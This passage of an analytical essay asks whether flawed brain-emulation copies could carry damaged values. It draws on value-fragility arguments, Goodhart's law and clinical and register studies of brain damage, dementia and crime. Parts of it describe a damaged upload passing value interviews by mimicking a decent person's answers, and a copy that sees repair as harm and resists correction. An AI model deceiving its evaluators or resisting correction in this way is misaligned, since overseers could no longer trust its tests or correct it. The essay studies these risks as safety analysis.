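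Salamon and Shulman point out in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that once developers find a version that works, they can immediately copy it onto all the available hardware. If the project picked one of the 100 survivors at random and made a million copies, it would have a 10 percent chance of making a million harmful workers.

The example counts broken uploads as harmless because the values of an upload that can't finish a sentence hardly matter. One could fairly object that those values should count too. Suppose 300 of the 900 failures also had ruined values. Then 310 of the original 1,000 uploads, or 31 percent, would have something morally wrong with them, compared with 10 percent of the 100 that work. The LessWrong commenter could therefore be right that working copies tend to be more faithful, but the ten working copies with something morally wrong with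 them are still the ones able to do harm.

The obvious remedy is to test values as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an interview catches eight of the ten harmful uploads and wrongly rejects nine of the 90 good ones. Of the 83 left, two are harmful, or about 2.4 percent. A real interview may catch fewer, because an upload that has lost its concern for others still has its original's memories and knows how a decent person would answer. It could also miss an error in the update rules, which might not show for weeks.

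Tests on animals would not reveal such faults, because they can show whether an emulated mouse learns a maze but not whether an emulated person would keep a promise. The 2026 assessment proposes comparing at least one emulated mouse's behaviour with a real mouse's before scanning a human, and warns that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to validate.

Tuning can have the same effect as discarding failures. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* worries that endlessly adjusting parameters could produce very good fits that hide bad models. Filling gaps with machine learning carries a similar risk, because it trains each part to produce the right output, whether or not the part works as the original did.

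### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value has many dimensions and that losing just one of them could make the future worthless, though he added that not every such loss would.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it gives itself the feeling of having helped a friend without helping anyone. A third values everything except conscious experience, and makes great discoveries that no conscious being enjoys. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most. In a damaged upload, the loss of sympathy is the most worrying of the three, because an upload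 without it could still be an excellent worker.

Katja Grace objects in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* that these examples leave out a whole value, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns what faces look like makes smaller errors of a different sort, and she suspects that values learned by a machine would be much closer to human values than a written list would be. She adds that the argument seems to depend on an AI taking over the world and keeping its values forever.

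Her distinction matters for uploads because an upload could be damaged in either way. Noise is like a slight blur in a photograph of a face, while a missing component could be like a photograph in which the face has no nostrils.

Some errors in an upload can do much more harm than others. In a made-up example, an upload governs a city and has 100 units of money to divide between food and safety. The true value of a division is √(food × safety), so the best choice is 50 units for each, with a value of 50. If noise makes the upload care slightly too much about food, so that it maximises food^0.55 × safety^0.45, it spends 55 units on food and 45 on safety, and the value falls to about 49.7, a loss of half a percent. If the upload doesn't care about safety at all, it spends everything on food, and the value is zero.

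The loss is total only because the formula multiplies the two goods, so no amount of food makes up for having no safety. If the true value were √food + √safety, dropping safety would reduce it from about 14.1 to 10, which is bad but survivable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) summarises a more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who in 2020 modelled human value as a set of attributes and found conditions under which every substitute goal that omits one attribute is catastrophic. According to the 2026 paper, Neth proposes also studying goals that respond to every attribute but are simpler than real human values. A crude but complete copy might have such goals.

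### Searching among more options

An error that is harmless in ordinary life may do a lot of harm when an agent has many more options. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For an upload, let G be how good an option is by the original person's values, and M how good it seems to the damaged copy. Their difference is ξ = M − G.

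El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of choosing options with very high M depends on how often extremely large discrepancies occur (the tail of ξ). If such discrepancies are rare enough, options that look excellent mostly are excellent. If they are more common, options look excellent mostly because the copy has misjudged them. They call Goodhart's law weak when pursuing M further becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M falls to zero in the weak case and becomes negative in the strong one.

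The average size of an upload's errors is a poor guide to its safety. Suppose a damaged copy judges nearly every option as the original would, but wildly overrates one in a million. When it chooses between three restaurants, it will almost certainly not encounter an option it overrates. If it becomes able to search through a billion ways of reorganising a country, it will find about a thousand that it overrates and rank them highest.

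This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry, but it doesn't show that values are fragile in every direction. Nobody has measured the tail of ξ for a damaged human brain, and people don't usually search a billion options for the one that scores highest. An upload that settled for a good enough plan, or consulted others before doing anything strange, would be much safer than one that always insisted on the highest-scoring plan.

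### Differences between ordinary people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay *An even deeper atheism* that the argument also applies to people. If extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values leads somewhere worthless, and people's values differ slightly, then each person's ideal future might be worthless to everyone else. Yudkowsky gives a future that repeats the best experience over and over as an example of disaster, but some of Carlsmith's friends would accept it.

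Carlsmith argues that people agree about most everyday cases partly because they formed their values on those cases. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both might support the same hospital, but with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it of life to prevent suffering.

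People can't rely on thinking harder to make their values converge. When a belief is wrong, events eventually show it, as when a bridge falls down. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, says that nothing similar happens to values. Two people could each reflect carefully, remove every inconsistency in their values, and end up disagreeing more. Most people's values might converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

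Carlsmith doesn't accept this argument. He says that the step from small differences to worthless futures needs much more explanation, and he thinks that very many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. He also follows the argument to the absurd conclusion that people who took it seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves after reading a book or falling in love.

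His argument can be used to check for consistency. If tiny differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then even an exact upload of a decent stranger is unacceptable as a ruler. If a decent stranger would be acceptable, then so are errors that leave an upload's values within the range of decent people. On this second view, an error that made a generous man as careful with money as his sister would be harmless. An error that removed all his sympathy could put him outside that range, and a gap in the functional model might give him values no human has had.

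### When an error corrects itself and when it grows

A damaged upload might notice its faults and repair them. Whether this works depends on whether human values have a broad basin of attraction, the term people in AI safety use for a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If they do, an upload could start with somewhat distorted values and still reach good ones.

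In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asks whether such a basin exists. He starts from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about corrigible agents, which accept correction. An ordinary agent with distorted values will pass them on to whatever it builds, but a corrigible agent with an imperfect understanding of what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it helps to improve that understanding.

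Dai replies that the overseer may have distorted values too. People can give too much weight to the ideology of their time, refuse to listen to arguments against it, and admire those who are morally certain. They can also be careless with untried experiences or self-modifications. A corrigible agent that serves such a person isn't safe unless the person's own values tend to improve. Dai also points out that if human values do have a broad basin, other ways of aligning AI can tolerate imperfect starting values too.

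One reader guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. A mind that checks its own reasoning for mistakes, using its best current idea of what a mistake is, might remove errors faster than it makes new ones. The reader thought that general principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and that experience shows which principles work. Dai was not reassured, because almost nobody was studying how people should work out what to value. Another reader doubted that generations of people and AI systems correcting one another would reach only one stable outcome.

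A simple model shows what the disagreement is about. Let e be the size of an upload's error, and suppose that each round of reflection multiplies it by k and adds a fresh mistake of size d:

e(t+1) = k·e(t) + d

If k is between 0 and 1, the error settles at d/(1 − k). With k = 0.9 and d = 0.01, an error that starts at 1 shrinks towards 0.1. With k = 1.1, the same error passes 100 within fifty rounds. Nobody knows the value of k for a damaged upload, and it could easily be below 1 for some faults and above 1 for others.

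It should be below 1 for faults that the upload can detect and wants to fix. If Marta's copy makes mistakes in arithmetic, the books won't balance and it will look for the cause. If it shouts at a colleague and feels ashamed, it has a reason to ask the engineers for help. But a copy that has stopped caring about the staff won't be troubled by that, and may see a repair as an attempt to make it worse at its job. *Value is Fragile* makes the same point about shattered values, which won't return because nothing is left that wants to restore them.

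Other people can supply the missing correction only while the copy is weak enough to switch off. The furniture firm's employees will complain about their wages, and the owner can switch the copy off.

Wrong update rules are especially likely to grow worse, because the upload would have to correct itself by learning with those same rules. If it learned slightly too much from each insult and slightly too little from each kindness, it would become more resentful and quicker to see insults every month. Self-modification is another danger. Salamon and Shulman warn that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them, and selection among self-modifying copies could favour some changes that a careful editor would reject.

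Developers have one remedy that doctors lack. They could save a digital mind at a good moment and later restart it from disk, as Salamon and Shulman mention. Restarting an upload from the same save every morning would keep errors in its update rules from building up, but the upload would also forget everything it had learned since then. Restarting would not help if the upload was already indifferent to other people when developers saved it.

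## Patients whose conduct changed after brain damage

Nobody has run a damaged upload, but doctors have long described people with damaged brains. Brain damage can change someone's conduct in at least three ways. The patient may want things he didn't want before. He may lose restraint and act on wishes he used to keep in check. Or his judgement may suffer, so that he wants the same things as before but misjudges what his actions will lead to. For example, a man who punches his brother-in-law may have come to hate him, may have lost his temper, or may have thought everyone would laugh. Case reports tend to describe what the patient did without identifying which of these changes caused it.

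### Phineas Gage and the accountant EVR

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He was talking sensibly the same afternoon. According to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006), the rod probably damaged the underside and inner surface of both frontal lobes. Gage's doctor, John Harlow, wrote that he became fitful, profane and obstinate, and made many plans that he dropped almost at once. His employers refused to give him his job back. Nobody gave him a psychological test, so the evidence is what Harlow saw and heard.

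There are good reasons to be careful with Gage's case. Harlow published his detailed account in 1868, twenty years after the accident and after Gage had died. In the meantime, Henry Bigelow of Harvard examined Gage and called him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Harlow had studied under a professor open to the idea that separate parts of the brain house separate faculties, while Bigelow's background inclined him against it. Gage also went on to drive stagecoaches, which is hard to reconcile with the description of a man who couldn't stick to anything, so some of the change may have been temporary.

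Later accounts have also exaggerated Gage's story. A 2026 case report, *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas*, describes Gage as having become violent. Harlow described swearing and stubbornness, which suggest lost restraint and perhaps poor judgement, but not a wish to hurt anyone.

Doctors know much more about EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant of 35 when surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. The damage was in much the same area as Gage's. According to Loring and Meador, EVR went back to work after three months, left to go into business with a man his firm had fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation, and two marriages ended. His basic skills, manners and temper remained appropriate.

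Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested EVR's social knowledge. He could still think of ways to handle an awkward situation and predict the likely result of each. They called his condition "acquired sociopathy", which seems harsh, since he mainly harmed himself. His trouble was with judgement, specifically with applying the knowledge he showed in the tests to his own life.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

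*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. All were injured as adults, by tumour surgery or a burst blood vessel. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Using interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severely impaired in five of the patients and more mildly impaired in the sixth.

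The patients answered yes or no to fifty imaginary proposals, as did twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | No significant difference |
| Moral, impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Personal harm, easy to judge | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All six refused every time |
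| Personal harm, hard to judge | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Odds of a yes 4.7 times those of healthy people |

If a healthy person would say yes half the time, odds 4.7 times as high mean a patient would say yes about 82 percent of the time. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two rules they still knew, that harming people is wrong and that saving more people is better. They answered like everyone else when only the first rule applied, but when the two conflicted, they lacked the horror that stops most people from deciding by the number of people saved.

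The patients' moral judgement had changed, but they approved of killing only where it would save more lives. The sample is small, the difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance, and the patients' answers about an imaginary baby don't show how they would act. Patients with similar damage also reject unfair offers of money unusually often, even though they lose money by doing so. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Such a patient could be colder than before about strangers and much more easily angered by insults.

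Damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, can push moral judgement the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to people who had lost much of the hippocampus. These patients were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several, and their skin responses showed more emotion. A review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, adds that ventromedial patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention. For example, they might think that someone who tried and failed to poison a friend had done little wrong.

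An upload with a fault in its ventromedial prefrontal cortex would still refuse to commit obvious cruelties, so an interviewer would have to ask about hard moral cases to detect the fault. An upload that governed a city would face such cases every week.

### Damage in infancy

Adults like EVR learned the rules of conduct before their injuries. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described a girl and a boy whose brains were damaged before they could learn them. A vehicle ran over the girl when she was 15 months old and damaged both her frontal lobes. Surgeons removed a tumour from the boy's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both appeared to recover, and as young adults they scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory and language.

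From the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. She stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and when she had a baby at 18 she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The boy managed to finish school, then ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. Neither showed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings were well adjusted.

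Unlike the adult patients, these two also did badly on tests of moral knowledge. They reasoned about dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds do, and could think of few ways to settle a quarrel. In a card game, both kept choosing decks that paid well at once but lost more in the end, as adults with similar damage do. The Iowa team suggested that the injuries had disrupted the system that learns from reward and punishment, so the children never acquired the moral knowledge that EVR kept. Their other brain regions didn't compensate for the damage, although children who lose the whole left cortex at that age recover language fairly well.

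Two patients is a very small sample, though the team knew of two earlier cases of people with early frontal damage who had also behaved badly all their lives. The Iowa pair clearly had poor restraint and judgement, but it is harder to say that their aims changed, because they may never have developed concern for others.

An upload of an adult would at first resemble EVR, because it would start with a lifetime of moral learning. But it would have to learn what counts as theft or cruelty in a world where people can be copied and run on rented servers. If a fault kept it from learning from other people's distress or disapproval, it might learn this as badly as the girl learned not to shoplift. An upload with wrong update rules could also lose the moral knowledge it started with. EVR kept his for years after his operation, but the rest of his brain still stored memories normally.

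### Offending that came and went with a tumour

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported the case of a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who had made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. In hospital he leered at the nurses and talked of raping his landlady. Scans showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. Surgeons removed it and the urges faded. Later the tumour grew back and he began collecting pornography again, but stopped after a second operation. Because the behaviour came and went with the tumour twice, coincidence is a poor explanation.

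The man's aims seem to have changed, since he denied any earlier attraction to children. Burns was less sure and told CBS it was possible that "the tumor released some pre-existing urges". The man also knew that his behaviour was wrong and tried to hide it, but said that the pursuit of pleasure overrode his restraint.

Other cases suggest a loss of restraint. *Cognitive profiles of paedophilic behaviour*, a systematic review from 2025, compares people who began to offend against children after brain disease with lifelong paedophiles. Those with brain disease generally act on impulse without planning, and may offend in public in front of witnesses. Every one who took a test of inhibition did badly, and 62.5 percent had trouble with social understanding. *To locate the damage which destroys speech*, a critique of attempts to locate paedophilia in the brain, notes that more and more researchers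 regard acquired paedophilia as one symptom of a general disinhibition.

*Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two professional men who became sexually attracted to children late in life, and suggests that brain disease raised their sex drive and unmasked a predisposition. This is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because a predisposition that a man has never noticed or acted on in sixty years is hard to tell apart from a new desire. The harm to his victims is the same in either case.

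### Mapping where the damage lies

People have begun committing crimes after lesions (areas of damaged tissue) in many different parts of the brain. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) collected 17 cases in which the crimes clearly began after the lesion. Some lesions were in the prefrontal cortex and others in the temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in every case.

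The researchers then used a technique called lesion network mapping. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain and used scans of healthy people to find other regions where activity normally rises and falls with activity at the damaged spot. All 17 lesion sites were linked to the same network, which includes regions involved in moral decisions, weighing up value and working out what others think, but not the regions for cognitive control or empathy. A further 23 cases, in which the timing was less certain, gave the same result.

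If the result holds, it is evidence that weak self-control alone does not explain the crimes, but the technique behind it is disputed. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technique produces much the same map for any condition, because every map uses data from the same healthy brains. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that the researchers got essentially that map again when they used imaginary lesions in random places.

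Michael Fox, who helped to develop the technique and worked on the crime study, replies that researchers can remove the common pattern by comparing one condition's lesions with another's. Darby and colleagues did this, using lesions that cause four other syndromes. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that van den Heuvel doesn't think such comparisons solve the problem, and that František Váša, a neuroscientist on neither side, thinks the truth is somewhere in between. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions with a different method and found only weak overlap between them. It is therefore doubtful that a single "criminal" network exists, though the 17 people did have lesions and did commit crimes.

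Christopher Filley and his collaborators compared 17 people who turned to crime after brain damage with about 700 whose damage had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss. The most commonly affected part was the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres connecting the amygdala, which handles emotion, to the underside of the frontal lobe. In *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, Filley (2026) says he thinks the fact that the crimes came after the damage suggests that the damage played a part, but that many people with damage to this bundle never commit a violent crime.

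Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, searched thousands of papers and found 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after a lesion, 30 of whom had committed crimes. The lesions fell into two groups according to which brain regions they were connected to. The researchers associate one group with disturbed motivation and the other with disinhibition, and 25 of the 30 offenders were in the second. But two raters who read the case descriptions without knowing which group each patient belonged to found no clear difference between the groups in irritability, impulsiveness or lack of remorse. The interpretation therefore depends much more on the disputed maps than on what the patients did.

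### Why published cases mislead

Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so published cases can overstate how often brain damage leads to crime. Suppose 10,000 people have a stroke in the same place and ten of them later commit a first crime. If doctors write up all ten but only five of the others, two thirds of the published patients will have committed crimes, although the true share is one in a thousand. Some of the ten might have turned to crime anyway. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one expert made this objection to the crime study and thought that many cases without such a link had probably gone unreported.

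The courts add to the distortion. Filley writes that neurological evidence featured in 12 percent of American murder trials between 2014 and 2024, and in a quarter of death penalty trials. People accused of murder are therefore more likely to have their brains scanned than people who have only become tactless. Miller and colleagues included 11 patients without any description of their behaviour, because their crimes, such as murder and aggravated assault, were so violent that no description was needed.

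The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood, and wrote that they generally did not steal or attack anyone. When the patients' impulsiveness did harm, it usually harmed the patients themselves. Population records are a better source than case reports for how often brain injury leads to violence, because they aren't limited to cases that a doctor found interesting.

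There may also be a bias in the other direction, because someone who became cruel, and was patient and careful about it, would be the least likely to see a neurologist.

### Whether any patient became a capable planner of harm

Few of these patients had both a lasting wish to hurt people and the ability to pursue it. Where Miller and colleagues' case reports gave enough detail to judge, most of the aggression was reactive or impulsive. The Iowa pair's aggression was impulsive too, and they covered up their misdeeds as transparently as small children do. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes an extreme case, PG, after an infection destroyed much of her prefrontal cortex. She swung between impulsiveness and apathy, and the only things she did on her own initiative were eat and play games.

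Two mass murderers are the nearest candidates for what the error claim says is rare: brain damage that gives someone the wish to do serious harm and leaves them able to do it. Charles Whitman killed 16 people in Texas in 1966 and left a note asking for an autopsy to explain his violent urges. Pathologists found a small tumour pressing on his amygdala, but according to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a connection. Robert Card killed 18 people in Maine in 2023, and his autopsy showed extensive damage to the brain's white matter, which some neurologists think may have contributed. Both men were able to carry out a massacre, but neither case can show that brain damage gave them the wish to.

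A more realistic worry is an upload that is capable but indifferent to others. One of Koenigs and colleagues' patients had an IQ of 143 and severely impaired empathy and guilt, so damage can remove concern for others and leave intelligence intact. They report no crimes by this patient. If EVR is typical, such people seem to be held back because they can't organise their own lives well enough to do much harm. That is a weak safeguard for an upload, because an employer who wanted useful work from a disorganised upload would give it schedules, reminders and supervision, which would supply much of what EVR lacked.

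### People who lost more tissue and kept their character

Some people lose far more brain tissue than Gage did without a change in character. KM fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed epilepsy and became violent, stubborn and destructive. He also seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbours by pretending to be in a rage. This is about the closest these reports come to describing a new and deliberate pleasure in upsetting people. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes.

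KM became pleasant and considerate. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though Loring and Meador point out that the second test used a different form. He served in the army until a seizure ended his service, and years later his relatives described him as his "old self". Penfield and the psychologist Donald Hebb concluded that a brain region that works abnormally can impair behaviour more than a missing one. In an upload, a badly modelled region might likewise do more harm than one left out.

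Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole brain hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, tested four adults who had this surgery between infancy and the age of 20. Their scores on social and emotional tests varied, but none was consistently impaired. *Outcomes of Disconnective Surgery in Intractable Pediatric Hemispheric and Subhemispheric Epilepsy* reports that children's social functioning improves once the seizures stop.

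These results are encouraging but give little direct evidence about character. Most follow-up studies record seizures, movement and intelligence, and nobody seems to have studied systematically whether the patients became less kind. The patients were also very ill before surgery. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* notes that the diseased hemisphere may have masked how much the healthy one had already taken over, which would make the recovery after surgery look faster than it was.

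The boy in the Iowa study lost part of one frontal lobe and fared much worse than people who lost an entire hemisphere, so the amount of missing tissue is a poor guide to the effect on conduct. Patients who do well after a hemispherectomy have a healthy half that can reorganise. An upload with a mistake in its update rules would have no healthy half, because the same mistake would be in both hemispheres.

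## How often injury, dementia and mutation are followed by violence

Case reports like the one on the Virginia schoolteacher can leave out people with similar damage who behaved well, but register studies count them. Sweden and Finland give every resident an identification number, so researchers can match hospital records with convictions or police reports across the whole population. The registers are much less useful for studying motive, because they record that a man hit someone but not what he wanted.

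### Brain injury and epilepsy in Sweden

Fazel, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Risk of Violent Crime in Individuals with Epilepsy and Traumatic Brain Injury*, followed 22,914 people treated in Swedish hospitals for a brain injury more serious than concussion. They matched each patient with ten people of the same sex and birth year, then counted convictions after the injury, up to 2009, for homicide, assault, robbery, arson, sexual offences and threats. Swedish courts convict people regardless of their medical condition, so an insanity defence could not remove patients from the figures. The researchers did the same for 22,947 people with epilepsy, and compared many of the patients with their unaffected siblings.

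| Patients | Comparison group | Patients with a violent conviction | Comparison group with one | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | General population | 8.8% | 3.0% | 3.3 |
| Brain injury | Siblings | 8.6% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| Epilepsy | General population | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| Epilepsy | Siblings | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.1 |

The odds of a conviction are the number of people who have one divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The ratios for the general population are adjusted for income, marital status and immigration, and those for siblings are adjusted for age and sex.

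Full siblings share half their genes and usually most of their childhood, so comparing them removes part of the family's influence. People with epilepsy show no clear difference in violence from their unaffected siblings, but people with a brain injury have twice the odds, which is reasonable evidence that the injury itself contributes to violence. Adjusting for drug and alcohol problems also lowers the general-population ratio for brain injury from 3.3 to 2.3, but this may overcorrect, because some people start drinking heavily as a result of an injury.

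Even the doubling may overstate the effect of head injury, because people don't get head injuries at random. A reckless man is more likely both to crash a car and to start a fight. Of 266,709 Swedes who had only a concussion, 7.9 percent were later convicted of a violent crime, not much below the 8.8 percent for people with worse injuries. Concussion does far less damage to the brain, so much of the violence probably comes from traits people had before they were injured.

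An Australian study, *The incidence and risk factors for incarceration for violence* (Guala, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traced 5,899 people who had gone to an emergency department with a brain injury between the ages of 18 and 25. Over the following 3 to 12 years, 188 (3.2 percent) went to prison on violent charges. Those who had been in prison for violence before the injury had almost four times the risk of the others, and those with an earlier record of risky drinking or drug use had about 17 times the risk of those without one. The study had no uninjured comparison group, so it can't show how much the injuries raised the risk.

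A conviction is also a poor measure of what somebody values. A man who breaks a stranger's jaw outside a bar and regrets it the next morning counts as violent. Marta's copy, which paid the furniture firm's staff late every month to earn interest, would not count, because Fazel and colleagues left out property offences. The Swedish figures are therefore mostly evidence about restraint, and a loss of concern for others could be much more or less common than they suggest.

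### Where the wound was

War wounds are closer to an experiment, because a man's temper has less effect on whether shrapnel hits him than on whether he is hurt in a bar fight. Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996), in *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, studied 279 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from Vietnam and 57 veterans without head injuries. The two groups had similar scores on an army intelligence test taken before they served. More than ten years after each man served in Vietnam, a relative or close friend, usually his wife, answered questions about his behavior. Fifteen questions dealt with aggression, from getting annoyed easily to getting into fights.

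Men with damage to the lower or inner surface of the frontal lobes scored higher than uninjured men, and also higher than men with wounds elsewhere in the brain. The second comparison is more convincing because both groups had served in the same war and had brain wounds. But the groups with damage only in those frontal areas were small, with 20 and 14 men.

Most of the aggression was verbal. Up to 60 percent of relatives of men with purely frontal wounds reported milder behavior, such as being easily annoyed, and at most 14 percent reported physical violence, such as fighting. The amount of brain tissue a man had lost made no difference to his aggression score. Men with damage just above the eyes tended not to notice their own aggression, so asking an upload whether its temper has changed may be unreliable.

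A wife's answers reflect daily life better than a court record does, but they can also be unreliable. Of the men who told the neurologist they were never violent, 18 percent had a relative or friend who disagreed. Grafman and colleagues suspect that some wives played down the trouble on one questionnaire because their husbands were in the room.

### Dementia and the loss of concern

Types of dementia can also be compared, because they damage different parts of the brain, often in people who have behaved well for fifty years. Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia starts in the frontal and temporal lobes and changes how people act while their memory is still fairly good.

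For *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2015), Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They counted any behavior during the illness that broke the law or might have led to legal trouble.

| Behaviour | Behavioural variant (171 patients) | Alzheimer's disease (545 patients) |
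|---|---|---|
| Any criminal behaviour | 37.4% | 7.7% |
| Theft | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Traffic violations | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| Sexual advances | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Trespassing | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Violence or threats towards people | 6.4% | 2.0% |

About half of the violence in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia was verbal, and the typical offender was a nuisance. One woman of 59 liked to empty bags of rubbish out of a moving car and watch each piece bounce on the road. Another patient kept asking strangers for their telephone numbers, and told the police he felt no remorse. The Alzheimer's patients' offences came more often from confusion. For example, a woman of 83 filled a trolley with food to donate, found that the shop had no food bank, and wheeled the trolley out towards a donation centre across the street.

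People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia can often say that what they did was wrong, and many do fairly well on ordinary tests of memory and even of planning. Early in the disease, they may be the closest medical analogue to an upload that has lost its concern for others but kept its abilities. Over a third of these patients did something the police might have investigated, but hardly any seem to have intended to injure anyone. This is some reassurance that such an upload would not be malicious, but very little that its indifference would be harmless.

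The clinic is a specialist centre and probably sees more than its share of difficult patients, but other studies find the same gap between the two diseases. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 studies and found criminal risk behaviour in more than 50 percent of patients with the behavioural variant and about 10 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the offences were minor. *Examining the propensity and nature of criminal risk behaviours* used a screening questionnaire and found an even higher figure, 65.6 percent.

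The figures for physical violence are less consistent. In Liljegren's thesis, which draws on 303 patients in Lund, Sweden, physical aggression was more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. A frightened patient who doesn't recognise the nurse undressing him may well hit her even if his values haven't changed.

Damage to roughly the same part of the brain can affect conduct quite differently depending on what has gone wrong inside the cells. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* examined 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. Among those with frontotemporal dementia, criminal behaviour was much more common when the disease involved proteins other than tau, a protein that builds up in some forms of the disease. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive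 Decline Among Aging Inmates* puts the difference at about ninefold.

### When patients lose the opportunity to offend

Finnish police records show much lower rates of offending than the clinics do. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* (Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues, 2025) covers 92,189 people with dementia, including 1,059 with frontotemporal dementia of all types. Of those 1,059, 899 had no recorded crime in the four years before diagnosis or the four years after, and only 22 started offending after diagnosis. Some of the difference from the clinics is a matter of definition, because police records leave out incidents that shops and neighbours don't report, such as some cases of public urination.

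Offending also falls as the illness goes on. In *Criminal Behavior in Early Onset Neurodegenerative Diseases* (2025), another Finnish study, 9.4 percent of people with frontotemporal dementia had a recorded crime in the year before diagnosis, compared with 6.3 percent of the general population. Three years after diagnosis, their rate was 4.7 percent, well below the population's. *Criminal Behaviour After Diagnosis of a Neurocognitive Disorder* (2023) found fewer than half the expected number of crimes among men with the disease, given their age.

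Any fall in offending among men with frontotemporal dementia probably reflects reduced ability and opportunity rather than better behaviour. By that stage many patients have lost their driving licences, live under supervision or can barely dress themselves. Ginters and colleagues found that patients who offended after diagnosis were younger and lived longer than those who didn't. This is partly because patients who live longer have more time to offend, but the researchers also suspect that advanced illness prevents offending.

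The study of injuries could also miss patients who want to hurt someone but are physically unable to. If a patient in a wheelchair comes to hate his neighbour but never manages to hurt him, the register will show no violence. An upload would not grow frail, and its employer would have good reason to give it tools, accounts and authority. The rate of violence among disabled patients could therefore be much lower than the rate among uploads with the same loss of concern for others.

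### The Dutch family and the MAOA gene

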